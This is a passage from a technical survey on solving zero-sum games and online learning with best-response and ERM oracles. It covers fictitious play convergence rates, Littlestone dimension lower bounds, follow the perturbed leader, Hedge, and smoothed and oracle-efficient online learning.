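Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono (2019) proved in *Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices* that the same game converges at Karlin's rate if the only change is that the players break ties by a fixed order of priority. By the same rough estimate, that takes 100 rounds.

That left open whether fictitious play could converge slowly without ties. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, found a game with ten actions per player in which exploitability falls only as t^(−1/3), although no ties occur after the first move. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, then proved that the rate can be as slow as t^(−1/k) for any whole number k ≥ 2. Their games have (k + 1)² − 5 actions per player, and every best response is unique after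 a prescribed first move. They developed the construction with help from ChatGPT and Gemini, and a machine-checked proof in Lean confirms it.

The construction starts from rock-paper-scissors, where both players repeat each action in runs that get longer from one phase to the next, so the first q phases last about q² rounds. Over those phases, the total payoff that the best action would have earned against past play grows only in proportion to q. Exploitability is proportional to that total divided by the number of rounds t, so it shrinks as q/q² = 1/q, or 1/√t. The construction then enlarges the game repeatedly, each time adding actions that make fictitious play repeat long stretches of the smaller game's sequence. After k − 2 enlargements, q phases last about q^k rounds and the total grows as q^(k − 1), so exploitability still shrinks as 1/q, which is now t^(−1/k).

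For k = 8, the game has 76 actions per player, and fictitious play needs on the order of 10^8 rounds to reach an exploitability of 0.1. These games are hard only for fictitious play, since linear programming solves a 76-by-76 table almost instantly.

The tie-breaking rule can also determine whether the players' average strategies converge. *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (2026) describes a game in which the averages oscillate under one rule and converge under another, as well as games in which no rule makes them converge.

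### Oracles that return a rule consistent with the data

Learning theorists study the same question with a different oracle. An empirical risk minimisation (ERM) oracle takes a set of labelled examples and returns a classification rule that makes the fewest errors on them of any rule in a fixed class. Assos, Attias and colleagues (2023) point out in *Online Learning and Solving Infinite Games with an ERM Oracle* that in a game, this oracle returns a best response to the history of play. When several rules fit the examples perfectly, they are tied best responses.

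In online classification, examples arrive one at a time, and the learner predicts a label of 0 or 1 for each before seeing the true label. If some rule in a given class labels every example correctly, the number of mistakes a learner must expect depends on the class's Littlestone dimension d, which Nick Littlestone introduced in 1988.

The Littlestone dimension d is the depth of the deepest binary tree that the class fits. Each branching point in the tree holds an example, with one branch for label 0 and the other for label 1. The class fits the tree if, for every path from the root to the bottom, some rule in the class gives the examples on that path exactly the labels along it.

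An adversary can force a deterministic learner to make d mistakes by walking down such a tree and declaring each prediction wrong. A learner who knows the class can make at most d mistakes by using Littlestone's Standard Optimal Algorithm. A tree of depth d has 2^d paths, and each path needs a different rule, so d is at most log₂ N for a class of N rules.

For example, with seven points in a row, there are eight rules that label the first k points from the left 1 and the rest 0, for k from 0 to 7. The adversary asks about the middle point, then the middle of whichever side is still undecided, then the last undecided point. These questions force three mistakes, and d is 3.

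A learner with only an ERM oracle does far worse. Assos and colleagues gave an algorithm that makes at most exponentially many mistakes in d, and Kozachinskiy and Steifer proved a bound of the same form in 2024. Both results need oracle queries only on examples that have already arrived. Assos and colleagues also used best-response oracles to find approximate equilibria of infinite zero-sum games whose fat-threshold dimension, a related measure, is bounded.

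In general, no learner can avoid the exponential. Attias, Hanneke and Ramaswami (2025), in *Tradeoffs between Mistakes and ERM Oracle Calls*, proved that for every d there are classes on which any learner makes on the order of 2^d mistakes in expectation. This holds even if the learner randomizes and calls the oracle any finite number of times, on any examples with any labels.

Their adversary divides the points into 2^d groups whose members always share a label, and shows the learner one point from each group in turn. The learner has no chance of querying a point from a later group early, because identifying one requires a random real number it has not yet seen. The groups have a hidden order, and every rule in the class labels the groups to the left of some cut 0 and the groups to the right 1. The adversary flips a coin to choose each group's label, then puts the group in the leftmost free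 place if the label is 0 and in the rightmost if it is 1.

In the proof, Attias and colleagues then let the adversary choose which of the tied best-fitting rules the oracle returns. The adversary picks one that gives the current group and all later groups the same label, regardless of the coin. The learner can only guess, so it is wrong half the time and makes 2^d/2 mistakes on average.

If the oracle chose uniformly among the rules that fit, this construction would be easy. Suppose r groups, including the current one, have no label yet. They are adjacent in the hidden order, and r + 1 rules fit the data, one for each place to cut. If the current group's label is 0, it is at the left end of these r groups, and all but one of the rules label it 0. If its label is 1, it is at the right end, and all but one of the rules label it 1.

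A learner that asks again in every round and copies the answer is therefore wrong with probability only 1/(r + 1). Over the whole sequence it makes

1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/(2^d + 1)

mistakes on average. For d = 10 this is about 6.5, against 512 with the adversary's choices. As with the hill game, the calculation applies to one construction and doesn't show that random selection helps with every class.

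A lower bound like Attias and colleagues' also holds when no rule in the class fits perfectly and the learner aims for low regret. Regret over T rounds is then at least of order √(T · 2^d). Assos and colleagues' algorithm comes close to this bound, with some multiple of d in the exponent instead of d, but it may need up to T^(2^O(d)) oracle calls.

### When the learner's own coins are enough

Randomising its own queries doesn't help the learner in these constructions, but it helps a great deal in at least one other problem. In that problem, the learner knows in advance which T items it will have to label, but not their ranking. The true rule assigns 1 to every item up to some cut-off in the ranking and 0 to every later item. The learner may submit any set of labelled items to an oracle, which returns a complete rule that fits them or reports that none exists.

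If the learner knew the order, it could make only about log₂ T mistakes. Attias and colleagues showed that a randomised learner can achieve O(log T) mistakes with O(log T) oracle calls without knowing the order. They asked whether randomised learners are provably better than deterministic ones, and *An Exponential Deterministic—Randomized Gap in ERM-Oracle Complexity for Thresholds* (Li, 2026) answered the question for this problem.

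Li fixes the selection rule before the learner starts. Under the minimal-prefix rule, the oracle returns the consistent labeling that assigns 1 to the fewest items. Every deterministic learner then has some order and cut-off for which its mistakes and calls total at least T, or T − 1 if the class excludes the labeling that assigns 0 to everything. With T = 1,000,000 items, a deterministic learner that guarantees at most 20 mistakes needs at least 999,979 calls in the worst case.

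The proof tracks the open items, which are those whose place in the order is not yet fixed. They form a block, with items committed to label 1 on its left and items committed to label 0 on its right. Under the minimal-prefix rule, the answer to a query ends at the last item that the learner labelled 1. Suppose the learner labels only a single open item, and gives it label 1. The adversary places that item at the far right of the block, so the returned rule labels the entire block 1 however the other items are arranged, and the learner finds out only where that item belongs.

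If a query labels some open items 1 and others 0, the adversary moves one of those labelled 0 to the far left. No rule then fits, and the oracle reports this. If the learner predicts the label of an open item, the adversary makes the prediction wrong and moves the item to the matching end. Each call and each mistake thus removes at most one item from the block. Since a deterministic learner is predictable, the adversary can work through the whole exchange beforehand and commit to a single order.

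A randomized learner avoids this problem because the adversary can't arrange the order around its queries. In Attias and colleagues' algorithm, the learner picks two undecided items at random and labels one 1 and the other 0, in whichever way a cut-off can fit. Every valid answer then puts the cut-off between them. With probability about one in nine, both items are in the middle third of the undecided ones, so the answer leaves at least a third of these on each side. The learner checks the split and draws again if either side has less than a third. It then predicts from the answer until it makes a mistake, and each mistake settles at least a third of the undecided items. With a million items, the learner makes at most about 35 mistakes and, on average, a few hundred oracle calls.

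So a suitable query here makes any oracle return a useful answer, however it chooses among best responses. In the hill game, the solver has no easy way to construct such a query, because an exact oracle is guaranteed to return the peak only if the solver has already listed the peak or strings just below it.

Li also proved that this use of randomness is nearly optimal. Under the minimal-prefix rule, a learner that makes Q calls on average makes at least about (T/128^Q − 1)/2 mistakes in expectation on some instance. With a million items and one call, the bound is about 3,900 mistakes. Keeping mistakes down to a power of log T takes on the order of log T calls.

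With a better selection rule, the learner doesn't need to randomize. If the oracle returns the middle one of all the cut-offs that fit the query, each answer halves the set of undecided items. A deterministic learner then makes at most ⌈log₂ T⌉ oracle calls and at most ⌈log₂ T⌉ mistakes on T items, which is at most 20 of each for a million items.

However, returning a middle cut-off isn't always enough. Li considers an oracle that returns the consistent cut-off closest to the midpoint of *all* cut-offs. The adversary can tell the learner the order of the first half of the items and label them all 1. From then on, the closest consistent cut-off is the smallest one, as under the minimal-prefix rule, so the learner must again make about T/2 mistakes and calls in total.

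These results apply to one class of rules, when the items are known in advance and the oracle returns complete rules. If the oracle returns only whether some rule fits, both kinds of learner need on the order of T calls to keep mistakes near log T. Li leaves open which selection rules allow fast deterministic learning, even for this class.

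## What changes when the oracle adds randomness to the payoffs?

If the oracle adds suitable random noise to every action's total payoff, two players can solve any zero-sum game in a number of rounds proportional to n, the length of an action in bits. When the actions are 1,000-bit messages, about 139,000 rounds are enough on average to reach an exploitability of 0.1, whereas the worst case with exact oracles is near 2^500 steps.

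Random tie-breaking helps only when actions are tied, and tiny differences in payoff can remove the ties. Adding noise to the payoffs still helps then, because it can give an action with a slightly lower payoff the highest noisy payoff.

Chen and colleagues call this kind of oracle a smooth optimization oracle. Let U(k) be the total payoff that action k would have earned against everything the opponent has played so far. The oracle draws a random number r(k) for each of the N actions and returns

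arg max over k of U(k) + r(k).

The definition doesn't specify the noise distribution. Without noise, the oracle is an ordinary best-response oracle. The row player wants to minimize its loss, so the payoff of a row is 1 minus the loss from playing it.

The noise is added to the total payoff, not the average, so it matters less as the game goes on. A random bonus of 5 points can easily determine which action is chosen after ten rounds, but after 10,000 rounds it matters only for actions whose totals are nearly equal.

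### Following the perturbed leader

In an algorithm called follow the perturbed leader, a player queries the smooth oracle about the history in each round and plays the answer. James Hannan published the original version in 1957. According to Mingfei Li's thesis on repeated games, Hannan's player responded to a randomly perturbed version of the opponent's past play. Kalai and Vempala (2005), in *Efficient algorithms for online decision problems*, added noise to each action's total and gave a much simpler proof.

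They explain the effect of noise by counting how often the leader changes. The leader is the action with the lowest total loss so far, and the player always plays it, losing between 0 and 1 in each round. When the leader stays the same, the player's loss equals the rise in the leader's total. A change of leader can make the player's loss exceed the rise in the lowest total, but by at most 1. The player's total loss is therefore at most the final leader's total plus the number of changes, which is a useful bound only if changes are rare.

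Suppose each action gets a random head start from the exponential distribution with density ηe^(−ηx). This distribution is memoryless, so the leading action is ahead by more than c with probability at least e^(−ηc), which is at least 1 − ηc. If its loss in the next round is c, it therefore falls behind with probability at most ηc. Over T rounds, the expected number of times the leader changes is at most ηT.

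The noise also has a cost, because the player may follow an action that leads only by luck. The largest of N head starts averages at most (1 + ln N)/η, and the truly best action has an average head start of 1/η, so luck adds at most (ln N)/η to the regret. The total is at most

ηT + (ln N)/η,

which equals 2√(T ln N) when η = √(ln N/T). The number of actions appears only as a logarithm because the largest of N exponential draws grows so slowly with N.

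### Gumbel noise gives Hedge

With a different noise distribution, follow the perturbed leader becomes Hedge, the algorithm that plays each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its scaled past payoff. Hartline (2026) mentions this equivalence in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, and Chen and colleagues use it in a proof.

The distribution is named after Emil Gumbel. One way to draw a Gumbel variable is to draw E from the exponential distribution with mean 1 and take −ln E. Let the oracle draw an independent E(k) for each action and set r(k) = −ln E(k)/η. It then returns the action with the largest value of

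ηU(k) − ln E(k),

which is also the action with the smallest value of E(k)e^(−ηU(k)).

Think of that last quantity as the time at which alarm k goes off. It is an exponential waiting time with rate e^(ηU(k)). When several independent alarms of this kind are running, the chance that a particular one goes off first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates. The oracle therefore returns action k with probability

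e^(ηU(k)) / Σₗ e^(ηU(l)).

This formula is called the softmax of the scaled payoffs, and it gives exactly the strategy Hedge plays. For example, if three actions have total payoffs of 10, 9 and 5 and η is 0.5, the oracle returns them with probabilities of about 59%, 36% and 5%. An exact oracle would return the first action every time.

Each call to the smooth oracle returns one action drawn from the strategy that 2^1000 weights would define, so the learner no longer has to update those weights every round.

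### Why Hedge has low regret

Let uₜ(k), between 0 and 1, be the payoff of action k in round t. Hedge starts every action with weight 1. In round t, it plays action k with probability pₜ(k), the action's share of the total weight Wₜ at the start of the round. After the round, it multiplies the weight of every action k by e^(ηuₜ(k)). The proof compares a lower and an upper bound on the final total weight, W_(T+1).

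For the lower bound, let B be the total payoff of the best single action in hindsight. The weight of that action alone ends at e^(ηB), so

ln W_(T+1) ≥ ηB.

For the upper bound, look at the growth in one round:

Wₜ₊₁/Wₜ = Σₖ pₜ(k)e^(ηuₜ(k)).

This is the average of e^(ηX), where X is the payoff of an action drawn from pₜ. Call the logarithm of this average φ(η). At η = 0 it is zero, and its slope there is Hedge's expected payoff in the round, hₜ. Its second derivative at any η is the variance of X under a reweighted distribution, and the variance of a number between 0 and 1 is at most 1/4. So φ(η) ≤ ηhₜ + η²/8. Since W₁ = N, adding up the T rounds gives

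ln W_(T+1) ≤ ln N + ηH + η²T/8,

where H is Hedge's total expected payoff. Combining the two bounds and dividing by η leaves

B − H ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

The left-hand side is the regret. The right-hand side is smallest at η = √(8 ln N/T), which gives

regret ≤ √(T ln N / 2).

The proof holds no matter where the payoffs come from, so the opponent may choose them based on everything that happened in earlier rounds.

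### Solving the game of 1,000-bit messages

Suppose both players use smooth oracles with fresh Gumbel noise in every round. In each round, each player calls its oracle once against the opponent's past actions and plays the action it returns. After T rounds, a player's average strategy is the list of its T actions, each with weight 1/T.

The exploitability of the average strategies equals the sum of the two average regrets. Since the players draw their actions independently in each round, the Hedge bound applies to both in expectation, so the expected exploitability is at most

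2√(ln N / (2T)) = √(2 ln N / T).

The players need T = 2 ln N/ε² rounds to bring this down to ε, with η set to 2ε. For N = 2^1000 and ε = 0.1, ln N is about 693 and η is 0.2, so the players need 138,629 rounds, or about 277,000 oracle calls in total.

A standard bound on sums of random deviations also shows that, in any given run, the exploitability of the lists is at most 0.106 with 99% probability. Checking a proposed equilibrium takes little work, so the players can start again if a run exceeds this bound.

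The number of rounds doubles when the messages are twice as long and quadruples when ε is halved. The constant depends on the noise distribution. With exponential noise, the leader-counting bound of Kalai and Vempala gives about 1.1 million rounds for the same target, eight times as many.

The lists are about as long as those in Lipton, Markakis and Mehta's proof that short solutions exist, but the follow-the-perturbed-leader algorithm produces them without being given an equilibrium.

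### Where the exponential work goes

This doesn't contradict Hazan and Koren's lower bound, which applies to exact best-response oracles. The smooth oracle is more powerful because a single call compares 2^1000 payoffs after adding independent noise to each. The algorithm makes few calls, but each call does an exponential amount of work.

In the hill game, the higher string wins. Suppose both players' likely choices are about equally high. A string above nearly all of these wins almost every round, while a typical choice wins about half the time. The log-odds that the oracle returns such a string then grow by about η/2 per round, which is 0.1 in the example. The peak starts with probability 2^(−1000), or log-odds of −693, so it becomes a likely answer after roughly 7,000 rounds.

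Halfway through the climb, a typical answer is among the highest 2^500 or so of the 2^1000 strings. Finding one of those by guessing would take about 2^500 look-ups.

The smooth oracle also deals with the regret problem in which tiny payoff differences removed the useful ties. With η = 0.2, after about 1,700 rounds, the bad rows are together outweighed by whichever of the 2^500 good rows the adversary hasn't yet passed. From then on the learner mostly plays a random good row, and the adversary would take far too long to pass it.

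In the hill game, an algorithm achieves very little by trying to imitate the noise with an ordinary oracle. It can add invented opponent actions to the history, so that each of its own actions gets an extra payoff. But if it invents k strings, they divide all the other strings into at most k + 1 groups by height, and every string in a group gets the same extra payoff. The strings above the highest invented one are still tied, so an exact oracle can keep returning a neighbour.

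*Oracle-Efficient Online Learning and Auction Design* (Dudík, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2016) describes the same obstacle in general terms. Independent noise requires one random variable per action, and an ordinary oracle can't optimise the perturbed payoffs because they no longer correspond to any list of opponent actions. *Smoothed Online Learning is as Easy as Statistical Learning* (2022) also rules out independent noise for each option, because the learner would have to enumerate the options.

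The lower bound implies that a small number of exact best-response calls and look-ups can't simulate a smooth call in every game. 277,000 smooth calls solve any game of 1,000-bit messages, but with exact calls and look-ups some of these games take about 3 × 10^141 steps, ignoring constants. Simulating a smooth call in those games must therefore take about 10^136 steps on average.

This doesn't rule out noise that takes less computation in games with more structure. For example, Kalai and Vempala choose routes through a network by adding noise to each link instead of each route. *Oracle-Efficient and Parameter-Free Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning* (Voitovych, Block and colleagues, 2026) adds noise to past data points when the data are not too adversarial.

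### Why the noise must be fresh

Chen and colleagues present a version of follow the perturbed leader that draws its noise once, before the first round. If the opponent's moves are fixed in advance, the expected payoff is the same as with fresh noise each round. But the learner's choices gradually reveal the noise, so the learner can do very badly against an opponent that adapts.

Suppose a learner has two actions, a and b, and its noise puts a ahead by 3.4 points at the start. In each round the opponent gives one point to one of the actions, and at first it always chooses b. The learner plays a for four rounds and earns nothing, then switches to b in round 5. The opponent now knows that a's head start is between 3 and 4 points, so it can predict every later move. From round 6 on, it always rewards the action that the learner is not about to play. The learner never earns another point, while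 a and b each receive about half the points, so the learner's average regret approaches 1/2.

Kalai and Vempala recommend drawing new noise in every round, as does Hartline. The learner's next action is then a new random draw, so an opponent who knows the payoff history learns nothing more about that action from the learner's earlier ones.

When an algorithm solves a game by having two learners play each other, each learner faces an opponent that adapts. If both drew their noise only once, they would be running fictitious play from a random starting point, and the regret bound would no longer apply.

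Reusing noise reduces the number of oracle calls in problems with few dimensions. Kalai and Vempala's follow-the-lazy-leader algorithm chooses its noise so that the perturbed totals usually stay the same from one round to the next. For a fixed number of dimensions, it needs a new oracle call in only about √T of T rounds. This reduction holds only against opponents that don't react to the learner's random choices.

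### Sampling an action without knowing its probability

The smooth oracle draws an action from Hedge's strategy but doesn't return that action's probability. Two learners can solve a zero-sum game without this probability, because each only has to play its action and record the opponent's.

Other methods do need the probabilities. Freund and Schapire's scheme needs them because the second player responds to the learner's current mixed strategy, which can spread its weight over too many actions to list in a query. A list of sampled actions can approximate this strategy, but by the argument for short lists, it needs tens of thousands of samples in every round to be accurate against every possible reply. Letting both players learn from single samples takes less work.

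Letting the other player respond to the single action the learner has just drawn would also be a mistake. The regret bound holds even if the opponent knows the learner's strategy, but not if the opponent also sees the current draw. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent who sees the draw wins every round.

Repeated calls with fresh noise do reveal the probabilities of common actions. If an action appears in 300 of 1,000 calls, its probability is about 30%. An action with probability 2^(−900) will in practice never appear, so repeated calls can't measure its probability. The average payoff of the sampled actions is much easier to estimate, because the error shrinks as one over the square root of the number of samples, however many actions there are. Chen and colleagues rely on this in their algorithm for internal regret, a stricter kind of regret.

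The exact probability matters most when the learner sees only the payoff of the action it played, as in the multi-armed bandit problem. Hartline describes the standard solution, in which the learner estimates every action's payoff in each round. It divides the observed payoff by the probability of the action it played and records zero for the others. If an action has a payoff of 0.6 and the learner plays it with probability 0.02, the estimate is 30 in 2% of rounds and zero in the rest, which averages to 0.6. A learner that has only the sampled action, and not its probability, can't do this division.

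Even with the probabilities, a bandit learner would need far too many rounds in the game of 1,000-bit messages. The best regret bound that Hartline reports is 2.63√(N ln N/T) per round for payoffs between 0 and 1, which is meaningful only when T is larger than N. Follow the perturbed leader avoids this problem because the smooth oracle's answer depends on how every action would have done against the opponent's past play.

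### The lower bound is on running time

Some accounts describe Hazan and Koren's result as a lower bound on regret. Chen and colleagues, for example, write that regret of order √N is unavoidable with an exact oracle unless the game has additional structure. This can't be literally true, because with payoffs between 0 and 1, regret after 1,000 rounds is at most 1,000, whereas √N is 2^500 for messages of 1,000 bits.

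The running time needed to bring the average regret below 1/2 must grow as √N. A learner that runs for much less time can have regret of about T/2 over T rounds on the hard instances, whatever the value of N.

Hazan and Koren point out that low regret alone doesn't require an oracle. The hard part is keeping the running time low when N is large. Over a million rounds with 2^1000 actions, ordinary Hedge has regret of at most about 18,600, while an efficient learner with an exact oracle may have regret of about 500,000. Dudík and colleagues and Voitovych and colleagues also correctly describe the barrier as a limit on efficient computation.

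## Which games can be solved with an ordinary best-response oracle?

The √N lower bound applies to the worst-case game, and many games are much easier. An exact oracle without added noise is enough if one player has few actions, if payoffs are linear in a short description of each action, if a short list of opponent moves is enough to distinguish all of a player's actions, or if the opponent's moves are spread out enough. The geometry of the strategy sets in sequential games such as poker also helps.

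### One player has few actions

Suppose the row player has M = 1,000 actions and the column player has 2^1000. The row player runs Hedge, and in each round the column player's oracle returns a best response to the row player's current mixed strategy. This is Freund and Schapire's scheme again, but the row player has only 1,000 weights to update, and each query to the oracle is a list of at most 1,000 entries.

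As before, the exploitability of the average strategies is at most Hedge's average regret, √(ln M/(2T)). Setting this equal to ε gives

T = ln M / (2ε²).

For M = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 6.908/0.02, which rounds up to 346 queries, regardless of the size of the column player's action set. To update its weights, the row player also looks up how each of its 1,000 actions does against each reply, which takes 346,000 look-ups. The column player's average strategy uses at most 346 actions.

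Freund and Schapire showed that boosting, which combines weak classification rules into a strong one, solves a game using a best-response oracle. One player chooses among perhaps a few thousand training examples, and the other among an enormous set of rules. The oracle is the algorithm that fits a rule to weighted examples.

The total work grows roughly as M, so a game can't require √N steps if M is far below √N. This is why Hazan and Koren's lower bound requires both players to have many actions. In their hill game, a query that lists all of a player's strings reveals the peak, and that query would take little work if the player had only 1,000 strings.

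The number of steps still depends on how many actions the smaller side has. If a hard game has M actions per player, adding 2^1000 columns that always give the column player a payoff of zero doesn't make the equilibrium easier to find, so the search still takes about √M steps. The worst case for games where one player has M actions and the other has far more is therefore between √M and M steps, ignoring logarithms and the target error.

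### Payoffs that add up

A game can be solved with a best-response oracle even when both players have enormous numbers of strategies, if the payoffs are sums over a manageable number of parts. For example, a traveller crosses a city grid of 500 by 500 blocks from the south-west corner to the north-east corner, always heading north or east, while an inspector watches 100 street segments. The traveller loses 1/100 for each watched segment on the route. The traveller has about 2.7 × 10^299 possible routes and the inspector has about 10^412 possible sets of segments to watch, but the grid has only 501,000 segments.

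Kalai and Vempala's version of follow the perturbed leader adds noise to the total past loss of each segment and takes the route with the lowest total. This needs 501,000 random numbers per round, one per segment, instead of one per route. The perturbed problem is still a shortest-path problem, so the same route-finding algorithm solves it.

To see why so little noise is enough, suppose the noise on each segment is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1/η. The perturbed totals then lie in a box with sides of length 1/η, and one round of costs shifts this box slightly. If a round's costs add up to A over all segments, the old and new boxes overlap in at least a fraction 1 − ηA of their volume, and within the overlap the traveller chooses routes with the same probabilities as before. Here A is 1, so seeing a round's costs in advance would save the traveller at most η on average.

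A traveller who did see each round's costs in advance would have regret only because of the noise. That regret is at most D/η, where D is the largest number of segments on which two routes differ. Each route has 1,000 segments, so D is 2,000. The actual traveller's regret is therefore at most

ηT + 2,000/η,

which is 2√(2,000T) for the best choice of η.

The inspector can do the same by adding noise to the past traffic on each segment and watching the 100 segments with the highest totals. For the inspector, A is 10 and D is 200, which gives the same bound. The sum of the two players' average regrets falls to 0.1 after 3.2 million rounds, each requiring one shortest-path calculation and one ranking of the segments. The bound depends on the length of a route and the number of watched segments.

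The payoffs don't have to be additive. Syrgkanis, Krishnamurthy and Schapire (2016), in *Efficient Algorithms for Adversarial Contextual Learning*, include submodular costs, where an extra element adds less to the cost when the set already contains more elements. Adding noise for each element leaves the cost submodular, so an algorithm that minimises submodular costs can still serve as the oracle.

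### Noise through invented moves

A route-finder accepts any list of segment travel times, but a general best-response oracle accepts only a list of opponent moves. Dudík and colleagues therefore add noise through invented opponent moves. Before each query, the learner adds a few of these to the history with random weights. This gives each of the learner's actions a random bonus equal to that action's weighted payoff against the invented moves.

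They describe the bonuses with a translation matrix Γ, which has a row for every action and a column for each of k random numbers α₁ to α_k. Action x gets the bonus

α₁Γ(x, 1) + ... + α_kΓ(x, k).

The matrix must be admissible and implementable. It is admissible if no two rows are the same. It is implementable if each column has a short weighted list of opponent moves against which any two actions' payoffs differ by exactly as much as their entries in that column. The learner needs only these lists, so it never writes out the matrix.

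Because the rows are distinct, switching to another action changes the learner's entry in at least one column, and such changes are unlikely. Suppose a column contains at most κ different values, at least δ apart. With the other random numbers held fixed, one more round of history can change the entry in that column only if the column's random number falls into one of a few narrow intervals. If that number is uniform between 0 and 1/η, this happens with probability at most 2κη/δ. Summing over all columns and rounds, then adding the regret caused by the noise itself, gives a total regret of at most 2k√(Tκ/δ) for an exact oracle.

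Dudík and colleagues apply this to auctions. Suppose a seller with one item sets a separate reserve price of 1/3, 2/3 or 1 for each of two bidders, which makes nine possible auctions. The seller ignores any bid below that bidder's reserve. The highest remaining bidder wins and pays the larger of their own reserve and the other remaining bid.

Two invented rounds are enough here. In one, the first bidder bids 1 and the second bids 0, and in the other the bids are swapped. The revenue in each round is the reserve of the bidder who bids 1. An auction with reserves r₁ and r₂ therefore gets the bonus α₁r₁ + α₂r₂, and any two auctions differ in at least one reserve.

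With many price levels, this matrix gives a poor bound because its columns contain many values close together. Dudík and colleagues improve the bound by using the binary digits of the reserves. In units of one third, the three reserves are 1, 2 and 3, or 01, 10 and 11 in binary, so the column of first digits is 0, 1, 1. To reproduce that column for the first bidder, the learner uses made-up bids of 1/3, 2/3 and 1 with weights 3, 2 and 4, and sets the second bidder's bid to 0.

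| First bidder's reserve | Revenue from bid 1/3 (weight 3) | Revenue from bid 2/3 (weight 2) | Revenue from bid 1 (weight 4) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1 | 2/3 | 4/3 | 3 |
| 2/3 | 0 | 4/3 | 8/3 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The totals are 3, 4 and 4, and they differ by the same amounts as the digits. Multiplying all three weights by a random number gives the two higher reserves a random advantage over the lowest one.

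With 100 bidders and 1,023 price levels, there are about 2^1000 possible auctions. With the simple matrix, average regret falls to 0.1 after about 4 trillion rounds. The binary matrix uses 1,000 random numbers and reaches the same regret after 800 million rounds, with one oracle call per round.

In a convenient special case, there is a list of k opponent moves such that any two of the learner's actions get different payoffs against at least one move on the list. Each move gives one column of the matrix. If the only payoffs are win and lose, k moves can distinguish at most 2^k actions, so a player with 1,000-bit messages needs a list of at least 1,000 moves. The hill game has no short list like this, because against a few invented strings, most of the other strings get the same payoffs.

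Syrgkanis and colleagues use the same idea for policies, which are rules that choose an action for each situation. They call a set of situations a separator if any two different policies act differently in at least one of them. Suppose a spam filter blocks a message if it contains any word on the filter's list, and the vocabulary has 1,000 words. The 1,000 one-word messages are a separator for the 2^1000 possible filters, because if two lists differ, some word is on only one of them, and only that list's filter blocks the message consisting of that word.

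The learner assigns these messages random losses, adds them to its history, and queries the oracle as usual. With a vocabulary of n words, Syrgkanis and colleagues' theorem gives regret of order n^(5/4)√T. Their summary of this example gives n√T, which is slightly better than the theorem supports. The learner must be able to construct the separator before it starts.

Later papers extend the translation-matrix method. *Adaptive Oracle-Efficient Online Learning* (2022) changes the condition on the matrix to get tighter bounds when the best action has a small total loss. *Improved and Oracle-Efficient Online ℓ₁-Multicalibration* (2025) uses the method for multicalibration, which requires a forecaster's probabilities to match the observed frequencies within many overlapping groups. Its algorithm also makes one oracle call per round.

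### Opponents whose moves are spread out

The hard regret problem relies on an opponent who can choose each move exactly. Smoothed online learning removes this ability by requiring the opponent to draw each move at random from a distribution. The opponent may choose a new distribution in every round, in response to everything that has happened so far, but no move may be more than 1/σ times as likely as under a fixed base distribution. At σ = 1 the moves are independent draws from the base distribution, and as σ approaches 0 the opponent becomes unrestricted.

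Most of this research is about classification. In each round a point arrives, the learner labels it 0 or 1 using a rule from some class, and the opponent chooses the true label freely. A game in which one text beats another fits this description if we treat the opponent's texts as the points and each of the learner's texts as a rule that labels a point by whether the learner's text beats it.

The simplest example is a class of cut-off rules on the line from 0 to 1. An unrestricted opponent can force a mistake in every round by repeating the halving strategy from the seven-point example indefinitely. After 20 rounds, the undecided interval is about a millionth of the line. If the opponent is restricted, with σ equal to 0.01 and a uniform base distribution, the next point falls in that interval with probability at most 0.01%.

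The bounds depend on the VC dimension d of the class, which is the largest number of points that its rules can label in every possible way. Cut-off rules have VC dimension 1, because if one cut-off labels the left of two points 0 and the right one 1, no other cut-off can label them the other way round. Their Littlestone dimension, however, is infinite.

*Oracle-Efficient Online Learning for Beyond Worst-Case Adversaries* (Haghtalab, Han and colleagues, 2022) gives an algorithm with one oracle call per round and regret of order √(dT/√σ), ignoring logarithmic factors. T moves by a smoothed opponent almost certainly look like a selection from about T/σ independent draws from the base distribution. The learner can therefore draw its own points from that distribution, give them random labels, and add them to the history as noise. It draws a Poisson-distributed number of points, which makes the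 counts of different points independent and the algorithm's stability easier to prove.

No oracle algorithm can fully avoid needing more computation as σ shrinks. *Smoothed Online Learning is as Easy as Statistical Learning* shows that a learner who commits to a rule before seeing the point needs running time of at least order 1/√σ, even with an exact oracle. Without limits on computation, the number of rounds needs to grow only with log(1/σ). Haghtalab and colleagues prove that learners with running time below order √(d/σ) have regret of at least order √(T√(d/σ)). This lower bound depends on σ in the same way as the upper bound on their algorithm's regret.

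For σ = 0.01, 1/√σ is only 10. But if the base distribution is uniform over N moves, an opponent with σ = 1/N can play any single move, and 1/√σ is √N again.

When an algorithm controls both players, smoothness also changes the game it solves. Suppose neither player in the hill game may play any string with more than 100 times its probability under the uniform distribution. Each player's best strategy is to play uniformly over the highest 1% of strings. This strategy is easy to approximate because about one in 100 random strings is in that set. The row player then loses about half the time, so the game's value is about 1/2 and no longer depends on the peak, which the players almost never name.

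### When the learner doesn't know the distribution

To invent points from the base distribution, the learner must be able to sample from it. *On the Performance of Empirical Risk Minimization with Smoothed Data* (2024) analyses a learner who can't, and who plays the oracle's answer to the history without adding noise. Voitovych and colleagues explain that this keeps regret low if some rule in the class labels every point correctly. In the game of texts, this condition means that one text beats everything the opponent submits.

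If no rule is always right, plain best responses can fail even with a single point, because the opponent can keep changing which of that point's two labels has appeared more often.

Two papers from autumn 2026 solve this more general problem by adding the noise to the losses on past points. In each round, the learner draws a fresh Gaussian number for each past point and adds it to the loss for labelling that point 1. The learner then finds the best rule with one oracle call. Buzaglo and Hazan (2026), in *Oracle-Efficient Online Classification with Stochastic Inputs and Adversarial Outputs*, prove that this works when the points are independent draws from an unknown distribution and the opponent chooses the losses after seeing the points.

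In the proof, the learner's choice among the rules that are nearly in the lead matters only if those rules disagree about the next point. After t rounds, they disagree about the next point with probability at most of order √(ln N/t), ignoring smaller factors. Adding this up over T rounds gives regret of order √(T ln N), the same as for Hedge.

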